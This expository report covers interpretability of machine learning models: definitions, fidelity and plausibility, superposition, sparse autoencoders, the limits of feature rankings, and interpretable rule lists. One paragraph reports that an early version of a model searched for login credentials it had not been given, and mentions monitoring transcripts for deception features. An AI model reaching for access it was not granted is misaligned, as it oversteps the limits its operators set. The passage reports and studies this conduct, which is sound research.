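# Interpretability as human-understandable explanation, and the problem of too many features

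## What interpretability means

Interpretability is the ability to explain a model's reasoning in terms a person can understand. In machine learning, a model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule learned from data. For example, a model might take an X-ray and produce a diagnosis, or take a loan application and approve or reject it. Some models use rules that anyone can read and understand. But in a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, the rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them.

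Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people want explanations from a system when nobody can write down in full what it ought to do. A bank can count how often a model predicts defaults correctly, but it cannot write a complete test for fairness, so it wants to see the model's reasoning and judge that instead. Postal-code sorters and ad servers run without explanations because their mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that they work. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar argument and retells a case from medicine. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them had died. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld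 the treatment that had kept these patients alive. Measuring the model's accuracy on those records would not have revealed the problem.

### A loan decision

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a rule of three terms. Starting from 2.0, the rule subtracts 3 times the applicant's debt ratio (debts divided by income), subtracts 0.5 for each late payment, and adds 0.1 for each year of the average age of the applicant's accounts. The bank lends if the score is zero or higher. Someone with a debt ratio of 0.6, three late payments and accounts averaging four years old scores 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.4 = −0.9, so the bank refuses. Real credit scoring can be fairly similar. The American company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs, and Lipton notes that FICO gives interpretability as a reason.

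The debt ratio, the late payments and the account age are features, which are properties that an explanation treats as single units. The numbers −1.8, −1.5 and +0.4 are attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to this one output. Sorting the features by the size of their attributions gives a ranking, with debt at the top. An explanation is an answer to why the model gave a particular output. For this applicant, a decent explanation is "too much debt and too many late payments".

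A neural network does the same job with more steps. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, usually replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result on. Training sets the weights through small corrections over many examples. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. One unit in a loan network might add twice the debt ratio to half the number of late payments and subtract 1. For the applicant above, its activation is 1.2 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.7. For someone with a debt ratio of 0.4 and no late payments, the total is −0.2, so the activation is zero.

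Attribution is already less simple here. Removing the applicant's debt lowers the activation by 1.2, and removing the late payments instead lowers it by 1.5. Together these make 2.7, more than the 1.7 to be explained, because the cut-off at zero makes the effect of each feature depend on the other. Any attribution method has to settle such cases by convention.

A feature can also be something inside the network rather than an input. For example, one could name that unit's activation "financial strain" and use it to explain the refusal. In a language model, a network that produces text, a feature is usually a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many units' activations. Tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a learned list that can contain millions.

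### Three definitions and where they part

Doshi-Velez and Kim start from the dictionary. For them, a system is interpretable if it can explain itself to a person or "present in understandable terms" what it does. They concede that they have no formal definition of explanation. Their definition is still useful because it is broad enough to cover both local explanations, such as why a bank turned down a particular application, and global ones, such as which patterns drive the bank's decisions in general.

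*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, defines interpretability as how well an observer can "understand the cause of a decision", an idea Miller credits to Biran and Cotton. This definition makes interpretability a matter of degree. It also requires understanding a cause, so Miller distinguishes explanation from justification. A letter telling a loan applicant that heavily indebted people often default gives a good reason for refusing the loan, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the actual decision.

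Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, consider a method interpretable if its user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". This can be measured, and they did so in a small pilot. Participants had to assign a photograph of an animal to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. According to the results reproduced in Jitkrittum's (2017) journal-club slides, people who could consult all the raw images got 56% right and took 1.86 minutes a question. With a few typical examples of each group, they got 75% right in 1.04 minutes. When the researchers added "criticisms", examples that the typical ones fail to cover, accuracy rose to 87.5% but the time went up to 1.37 minutes. The definition gives no way to weigh that gain in accuracy against the extra time. The pilot mainly shows how one might run such a test, because it had only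 four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum lists among the open questions, and they predicted a grouping of pictures rather than the output of a neural network.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) treats Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition as vaguer than Miller's but essentially consistent with it. That is fair for most systems, but some borderline systems meet only one of the two definitions, and the loan office has examples of each kind.

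A loan officer who has worked with a neural network for years might know that it rejects almost everyone with more than two late payments. She can predict its decisions quickly and nearly always correctly, so the network passes the test of Kim and colleagues. But the network may be basing its decisions on postcodes, with late payments being common in the postcodes it marks down. In that case she does not know the cause of any of its decisions, so the network does not meet Miller's definition.

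The reverse also happens. Suppose the officer learns that the applicant in the example would have scored +0.6 and got the loan without the three late payments. She then understands a cause of this refusal, but she can't predict what happens to the next applicant because she knows none of the other weights.

Or suppose the bank trains a second model on old letters by human loan officers and uses it to write a reason under each refusal. The reasons are clear, so they literally "present in understandable terms", though Doshi-Velez and Kim surely want more than that. A stated reason may not be what caused the refusal, and someone who relied on these reasons to predict the next decision could be badly wrong.

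Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, try to bring the informal definitions under one formal condition. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's words. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The equation holds when translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and reasoning it out yourself. Interpretability is therefore relative to a user, since a different h may fail where the first succeeded. It also comes in degrees, since the equation can hold for some inputs and not others. Checking it case by case is impractical. Twenty yes-or-no questions on a loan form already give 2²⁰ possible applicants, more than a million, and an image of ten by ten black or white pixels gives about 10³⁰ possibilities.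 Barbiero and colleagues propose having the model decide using a much smaller set of concepts that the user shares, so that ten yes-or-no concepts, for example, leave 1,024 cases to check.

The condition is clearly better than the usual standard, which Doshi-Velez and Kim describe as "you'll know it when you see it". But the condition compares only answers, and two procedures can agree on every answer while working quite differently inside. Whether that difference matters depends on what the explanation is for.

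### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying in what sense. He sorted the senses into two groups. A model may be transparent, so that a person can see how it works, or it may stay opaque while someone explains it afterwards, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation.

Transparency has three forms. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The three-term loan rule easily meets this standard, but a thousand-term rule of the same kind does not, so Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) are not inherently interpretable. A big enough decision tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton admits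 that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive meaning of its own, even if nobody can hold them all in mind together. The thousand-term loan rule can still meet this requirement if its inputs are things like late payments rather than engineered quantities with no intuitive meaning. Lipton warns that these meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity, so it doesn't reflect vaccination alone.

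Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This kind of transparency may reassure an engineer who has to retrain the model on new data, but it doesn't help a refused applicant understand the decision.

Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, comparisons with similar past cases, and simple models that imitate a complicated one near a single input. Their great advantage is that they don't require giving up predictive accuracy. People also explain their own decisions this way, and we accept their reasons even though the brain is as opaque as any network. Lipton thinks this should make us more careful. He cites reports that admissions officers attributed decisions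 to "leadership" or "originality" when those reasons disguised racial or gender discrimination, and he warns that a system tuned to satisfy its audience could learn to give similarly misleading explanations.

The taxonomy is still in use, but it has not settled how people use the word "interpretability", as was hoped. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by the three forms of transparency and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, yet it still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

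### Fidelity, comprehensibility and plausibility

The definition in the opening sentence requires an explanation that is about the model's actual reasoning and that a person can understand.

The need for an explanation is easy to overlook because other information can be informative too. A printout of the applicant's form and the model's error rate for the past year are both accurate and readable, but neither explains why the bank refused the applicant.

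An explanation should be about the model's actual reasoning, and fidelity is how accurately it matches what the model computes. Many papers call this faithfulness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two strengths of it, behavioural and explanatory. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps match the model's own steps. Suppose the bank fits a short scoring rule to its neural network's past decisions. The rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one so that people can explain the simpler one instead. If the surrogate reproduces every decision on file, its behavioural faithfulness on those files is perfect, but it may still use late payments where the network uses postcodes.

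Measuring fidelity is hard because nobody has a complete account of the network's reasoning to compare an explanation against, so researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, reports that they rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to underspecified questions. On this view, a network has no single correct explanation until someone specifies which behaviour to explain, what form the explanation may take, and how to score a mismatch. Once these are specified, finding the best explanation is an objective problem, and the remaining mismatch indicates whether that form of explanation was adequate. The questions "Why did the bank refuse her?" and "What drives the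 bank's refusals in general?" can have different answers that are both faithful.

Comprehensibility serves the remaining demand: how well the intended person can understand and use the explanation. It depends on who that person is and how long they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside, which someone must grasp quickly, with a scientific question on which a researcher may happily spend hours. They also propose ways to test it, among them forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and try to say what the model will output, whether or not the model is right. That is the definition of Kim and colleagues again, in the humbler role of one test among several. (Been Kim is an author of both papers.)

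Fidelity and comprehensibility are independent. A printout of every weight in the network, in order, has perfect fidelity but is incomprehensible. The letter-writing model gives a comprehensible explanation, but there is no reason to expect fidelity. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, reports that Gilpin and colleagues make the same distinction, contrasting "interpretability", a description people can understand, with "completeness", an accurate description of the mechanics.

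Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is true of the model. It is easy to mistake for either of the other two qualities, because readers tend to believe an explanation they find clear and sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on faithfulness. An applicant who gets a convincing but false explanation might pay off her debts, apply again, and be refused again, whereas a baffling explanation would have alerted her to the problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, arguing that persuasion is a goal of the explainer and not a merit of the explanation. That seems right, and it creates a difficulty for research, because asking people whether they like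 an explanation mostly measures plausibility.

### Explaining and interpreting

Researchers use "interpret" and "explain" inconsistently. Miller equates interpretability with explainability. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) reserves interpretability for understanding a model's inner workings, and explainability for connecting that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, distinguish the terms differently, and their distinction is the most relevant to networks with too many parts.

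Erasmus and colleagues draw on what philosophers of science have meant by explanation since the 1940s. Every explanation has something to be explained, something that explains it, and a process that connects the two. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, that process is a valid deduction from premises that include at least one law. The conclusion still follows when the premises are longer and more detailed. Erasmus and colleagues also examine three other accounts, which explain things by statistical laws, by causal processes, or by the parts of a mechanism and what they do. They find in each case that added complexity can make an explanation worse but doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

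Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast-tissue density and that agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in a clinic. To explain why it graded a particular image as dense, one could list the numbers that encode the image and every weight in the network, add the rule that the image goes to the most probable class, and deduce the result. That is a full explanation by Hempel's standard, but no radiologist could use it. A radiologist needs an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as something one does to an explanation to obtain another, more understandable one. One might restrict the explanation to a single patient, approximate the network with a simpler function, or replace a bare variable with its meaning, such as "radiologically white tissue".

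Some philosophers, including van Fraassen and Achinstein, object that purpose and audience help determine whether something is an explanation, so a printout nobody can follow explains nothing. Erasmus and colleagues answer that understanding requires both an explanation and something on the person's part, so a failure to understand does not prove that the explanation was missing. They accept that, on this view, a great many bad explanations still count as explanations.

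This is partly a disagreement over the word "explanation", and an opponent could call the printout a "description" without weakening their case much. Whichever word is used, if Erasmus and colleagues are right, complexity reduces people's understanding of a network but not its explainability, because anyone with access to the weights can get a complete account of its computation. This contradicts the common claim that accurate models are less explainable than simple ones.

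This report uses "interpretability" as defined in the first sentence, and "explanation" in the broad sense that includes incomprehensible explanations. The definition is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's, but it specifies that the explanation must be of the model's reasoning, which excludes a clear letter that doesn't describe that reasoning. It also covers the causes in Miller's definition. Successful prediction is good evidence that someone understands a model, but it should not be the definition, because the loan officer could predict decisions without suspecting that postcodes played a role. Requiring simulatability would be too strict, since it would rule out every large network from the start, and a definition based only on usefulness would leave out the person who is supposed to understand.

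## Why a ranking of a million features does not explain a model

A ranking explains the loan decision fairly well because it has three entries and everyone knows what they mean. Researchers who break a language model into features end up with a million or more. Sorting them by attribution is easy, but a person still can't understand the model by reading the sorted list.

### Superposition

Finding out what each neuron in a language model responds to mostly fails to explain the model, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because a network may store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which they call superposition.

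Even a single number can hold two features. Suppose a positive value means that a text is in French and a negative value means that it mentions a dog. One unit with a cut-off at zero can detect the French, and another can flip the sign and detect the dog. This fails when a French text mentions a dog, because the two signals cancel, but it works well if such texts are rare. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), as the two features become rarer, units with a cut-off can recover nearly all of the variation in both, while the best possible reading without a cut-off misses at least half.

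Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

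The pentagon also shows how superposition causes errors. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the reading along either neighbour's direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of zero. This false signal is called interference. The readings along the other two directions are −0.81. A cut-off slightly above 0.31 removes all of these errors. But if features 1 and 3 are both on with strength 1, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them and is off, is 0.62. Anything that relied on these readings would pick the wrong feature. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, two or more are on together for only about 8% of inputs, so such mistakes are rare enough to be tolerable.

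A language model has thousands of dimensions rather than two, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for millions of features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how closely their small networks resemble real ones. Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove the hypothesis either, because, as Shi and colleagues note, neurons also become polysemantic when perpendicular features don't line up with them.

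### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, the activations at one point in a language model are a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder is trained to learn that set from examples. Most versions follow the same steps. The notation here follows *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models.

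1. **Encode.** Take the activations x, a list of n numbers, and compute W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>, where W<sub>enc</sub> is a learned table of weights and b<sub>enc</sub> a learned list of constants. This gives one score for each of M features, with M much larger than n.
2. **Keep few active.** Set most of the scores to zero. The remaining scores are the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on.
3. **Decode.** Each feature i has a learned direction dᵢ. Multiply every direction by its strength and add them up, along with another learned constant, to get an approximation x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b<sub>dec</sub>.
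4. **Compute the loss.** The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, which is the squared error of the approximation plus λ times the number of active features. Training adjusts the weights to make it as small as possible.

In the pentagon example, feature 1 points along the first axis. If the activations are (2.0, 0.3), their scores along the five directions are 2.0, 0.9, −1.4, −1.8 and 0.3. Keeping only the largest score and decoding gives (2.0, 0), with a squared error of 0.09. A combination of features 1 and 2 could reproduce the activations exactly. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per feature, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 for one feature and 0.20 for two, so the autoencoder gets a lower loss by using one feature and accepting a small error. If λ were below 0.09, using two features would give the lower loss.

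The main versions differ in how they keep the number of active features low. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, which makes training easier. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected that this penalty pushes every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. They kept only the k strongest features, so they needed no such penalty. McDougall and colleagues gave each feature its own learned threshold, so that a complicated input can activate more features than a simple one.

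### How many features there are

Templeton and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the features in the longest list were never active, which leaves about 12 million in use. In the same year, Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a list of 16 million features for GPT-4 and reduced the share of idle features to 7%, partly by adding a term to the loss that trains idle features.

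Nothing suggests that these lists were long enough. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need longer lists to reach the same error, and Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that a language model can probably detect millions or even billions of features.

Small models yield long lists too. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a list of 589,824 features for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards. The list has 49,152 features for each of 12 layers, and on average 79 of the total are active. The method used to find them is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation inside the network's layers instead of reconstructing their activations.

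More recent public lists are mostly shorter for each layer but cover more layers. McDougall and colleagues' lists have up to a million features at selected layers of Gemma 3, with a target of 10 to 150 active. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, 50 or 100 of them active. Its lists for one of those models, Qwen3.5-27B, have about 80,000 features in each of 64 layers, or roughly five million in total. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents lists of up to 65,000 features at three places in every layer of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. That model has 28 layers, so the total is also more than five million.

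### A short ranking leaves most of the total out

If only a hundred or so features are active for one token in one layer, a ranking for that token and layer needs only that many entries, since inactive features contribute nothing. But an answer can depend on every token of the prompt and on every layer. In Qwen3.5-27B, 100 active features in each of 64 layers make 6,400 entries per token, so a prompt of about 160 tokens, a longish paragraph, produces about a million. Some of these entries are the same feature at different places in the text. An explanation of how the model behaves in general also has to account for features that this prompt didn't activate.

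Suppose, then, that a million features contribute to an output, and that the size of the contributions falls as 1/rank. The second feature contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.39.

The top 10 features add up to 2.93, about 20% of the total. The top 1,000 account for about 52%. It takes about 750 features to reach half the total and about 237,000 to reach 90%.

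The 1/rank pattern is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If contributions fell as 1/rank² instead, the top 10 features would account for 94% of the total, and a short list would be enough. Anyone who cuts a ranking short should check how concentrated the contributions are.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, propose a measure for this. Ignore the signs of the attributions and divide each one by their total, so that feature i has a share pᵢ and the shares add up to 1. The complexity of the explanation is the entropy of these shares:

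−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p<sub>d</sub> ln p<sub>d</sub>).

The entropy of the shares is zero if one feature has the whole total, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, if all d features contribute equally. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective count, which is the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. For the loan applicant, the attributions of −1.8, −1.5 and +0.4 give shares of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.11. Their entropy is 0.96, so the effective count is 2.6 features out of 3. For the million features whose shares fall as 1/rank, the entropy is 9.29 and the effective count is about 11,000.

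That is far fewer than a million, but still far too many for a person to take in.

A low count doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long list of features could reproduce every set of activations perfectly with one active feature, by having a separate feature for each possible set. Every ranking for a single set of activations would then have one entry and an entropy of zero. Nobody would learn anything from the ranking, because its one entry would just be a label for those activations.

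### Different computations can have the same ranking

Even someone who read the whole list would not learn from it how the features work together. The Shapley value, a popular way of computing attributions, shows this clearly.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Start with every feature at a baseline, such as zero, and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. The output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change when it is switched on, averaged over every possible order of switching. If v(S) is the output with only the features in the set S switched on, and there are n features, the value for feature i is

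φᵢ = (1/n) × the sum, over all sets S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S that leave out i.

This is one convention for handling the awkward unit in the loan network, which adds 1.2 for debt and 1.5 for late payments, subtracts 1, and cuts off at zero. Debt alone gives an output of 0.2, late payments alone give 0.5, and both together give 1.7. Debt therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.7. Late payments add 0.5 if they come first and 1.5 if they come second, for an average of 1.0. These averages add up to 1.7, the unit's output with both features, whereas the effects of removing each feature added up to 2.7.

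Shapley values always account for the full difference from the baseline in this way, which is an advantage. But consider three models with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. In all three, both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output with neither | With a only | With b only | With both | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
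| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average of a and b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND model, a adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the OR model it is the other way round. In the average, a adds 0.5 either way. So all three models get the same attributions and the same ranking.

The difference would matter a lot to a loan applicant who has both high debt and a record of late payments. Let a be high debt, b be late payments, and the output be a risk score, with the bank refusing anyone who scores 1. If the bank uses AND, she can get the loan by fixing either problem. If it uses OR, she has to fix both. If it uses the average, fixing one halves her score, which is enough for this loan but perhaps not for a stricter bank. She can't tell which rule the bank uses from a letter that attributes half of the refusal to each problem.

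One can also measure interactions between features. For two features, the interaction is the output with both on, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. This is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average, so it distinguishes the three models. But including interactions makes the list much longer, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and some interactions involve three or more features.

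One number can fail to capture the effect of even a single feature. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version of the model searching for login credentials it hadn't been given. Researchers re-ran the episode while strengthening or weakening a feature they had labelled "unsafe and risky code". Weakening it made the model search less and do the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also made the model search less, because the model more often refused to go on. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more likely and further strengthening made it less likely. The researchers suspect that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. A single positive or negative attribution for this feature would therefore be wrong at some strengths.

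### Most entries have no reliable name

The entries in the loan ranking have obvious meanings, but a sparse autoencoder produces only numbered directions. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For long lists, researchers have a language model read these texts and summarise what they have in common.

Such names are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores high on an automated test proposed by other researchers, because the test mostly measures recall, the share of the feature's activity that the label covers. The label has low precision, the share of matching texts on which the feature is active, but precision takes a lot of computation to measure. Someone who found "stop" at the top of a ranking might conclude that the model was responding to an instruction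 to stop, when the phrases mean the opposite. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with longer lists, because the features in them are more specific.

A feature's name can also be accurate only for its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose highest activations were almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower strengths, it also responded to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is unrelated to the bridge most of the time it is active. Both descriptions can be true, since weak activations can outnumber strong ones. This problem probably affects rankings more than other uses of features, because a weakly active feature can still get a high attribution if the rest of the network is sensitive to it.

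The top-ranked feature can be puzzling too. Goodfire gave GPT-2 Small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined how the model chose a later year to finish it. The highest-ranked input to the answer "18" was a feature whose example texts suggest the name "larger year", because it is most active on the larger years in texts full of dates. Yet when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature's contributions did not clearly depend on it. The feature could promote "62" as the ending even when the war began in 1790. The researchers suggest this is because an attribution isolates one feature, while the example texts show it active alongside all the others.

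Even if every label were perfect, reading a million of them at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. The roughly 12 million features in use on Anthropic's longest list would take about eight years of full-time work. The top 750, which account for half of the total, would take only about an hour, but the reader would still have no idea how any of them fit together.

### What a ranking is good for

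Rankings are still useful for finding a particular feature. When a model unexpectedly mixed Chinese into its response to an English prompt, the Qwen Team ranked the features by how active they were on that response and found a Chinese-language feature among the most active. When they suppressed it, the Chinese text disappeared and the English remained. Researchers can debug this way without understanding the rest of the list, because the fix tests whether they chose the right feature.

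He and colleagues looked for features connected with refusal by checking which ones were active most often and most strongly while a model refused requests. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using attributions to pick out features that mattered to a behaviour. Its researchers also searched training transcripts for those on which features for things like deception were unusually active. They had a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception, and reviewed the most worrying clusters by hand.

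In all of these cases, the ranking narrowed down where to look, and people or other programs did the explaining afterwards. Goodfire's analysis followed the same pattern. The researchers took the top 16 features for each of the ten most likely answers, 160 before removing duplicates, and then chose the clearest and most interesting ones by hand. That is a sensible way to explore, but a hand-picked selection may make the other features seem clearer than they are. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of sparse autoencoders as "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret".

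### What has to be added

Turning a ranking into an explanation requires grouping the features, describing how the groups are related, and stating how much has been left out.

Grouping features changes their order as well as the length of the list. Each late payment in the loan rule subtracts 0.5. If the bank listed the applicant's three late payments separately, debt would come first with 1.8, followed by three entries of 0.5, and would look far more important than anything else. Together, the late payments come to 1.5, almost as much as the debt. Long lists have the same problem when they split a broad feature into several narrow ones, because each narrow feature ranks lower than the broad one would. One of Goodfire's features contributes only when the war begins between 1706 and 1714, and it mainly promotes endings from 10 to 30. It looks like one piece of a general rule for choosing a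 later year, although that would need checking. Goodfire skipped the step of merging similar features.

Relations between features distinguish the bank that uses AND from the bank that uses OR. In a language model, these relations also include which features activated which others on the way to the output, and attribution graphs try to show this.

Any short explanation leaves something out. Whoever writes it has to state how much, because the reader can't tell from the explanation alone. In the 1/rank example, a list of the top 10 features should come with a note that they carry only 20% of the total. Even the full list would be incomplete, since a sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations exactly.

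The explanation for the applicant who scored −0.9 fits in a few lines. The bank refused her because of her debt and her three late payments together, and she would have got the loan if either one had been absent. The explanation leaves out the age of her accounts, which raised her score by 0.4 but did not change the decision.

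## First view: use models simple enough to follow whole

Some researchers conclude from the length of these lists that people who need explanations should use simpler models. If an accurate account of a model is too long for anyone to grasp, they consider that a flaw in the model. The three-term loan rule needs no separate explanation because it is short enough to read. On this view, a bank that replaces the rule with a neural network and then looks for ways to explain the network could have avoided the problem by keeping the rule.

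### Rudin's argument

The best-known defence of this view is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. People often explain a black box with a surrogate, a second model that imitates it. If the surrogate gives the same output for every input, it can replace the black box. Otherwise it is wrong for some inputs, which is why Rudin concludes that "Explanations must be wrong". An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people who receive it, and those people can't tell that theirs is wrong.

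Even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the original model can mislead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

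This argument is strong against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but weaker against true statements about part of one. For example, "You would have got the loan without the three late payments" is incomplete but correct. Rudin has a different objection to such statements, which affects their usefulness but not their truth. Several changes might each reverse the decision, and the bank doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better job.

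Rudin demands interpretable models only for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, where black boxes also cause practical trouble. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Rudin considers banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

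### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Both proposals assume that accurate interpretable models exist. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that includes Rudin, built one to compare with COMPAS. This is the entire model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
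3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The model predicts that a woman of 30 with three prior offences will not be re-arrested, but with a fourth offence it would predict that she will be. Readers can also easily find something to object to, such as the first rule, which classes a man of 19 with a clean record as a likely offender because of his age and sex alone.

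The list looks like something a person made up, but a program called CORELS found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the people in the training data, or about 31 of 6,217. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which make 1.77 million possible sequences of three and 211 million of four. The first rule that fits a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo earlier mistakes. Once a list's opening rules have made too many mistakes to beat the best list so far, the program can discard every list that begins with them without trying each one. It can therefore prove that no list built from these conditions does better on the training data.

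Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people whom COMPAS had assessed in Broward County, Florida, and counted a new charge within two years as re-arrest. They divided the records into ten parts, built a list from nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each part. Seven of the ten runs produced the list above or an equivalent, and the other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25. Average accuracy was 66.5% for the lists and 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviation across the ten tests was nearly two points for each, so their accuracy was effectively equal.

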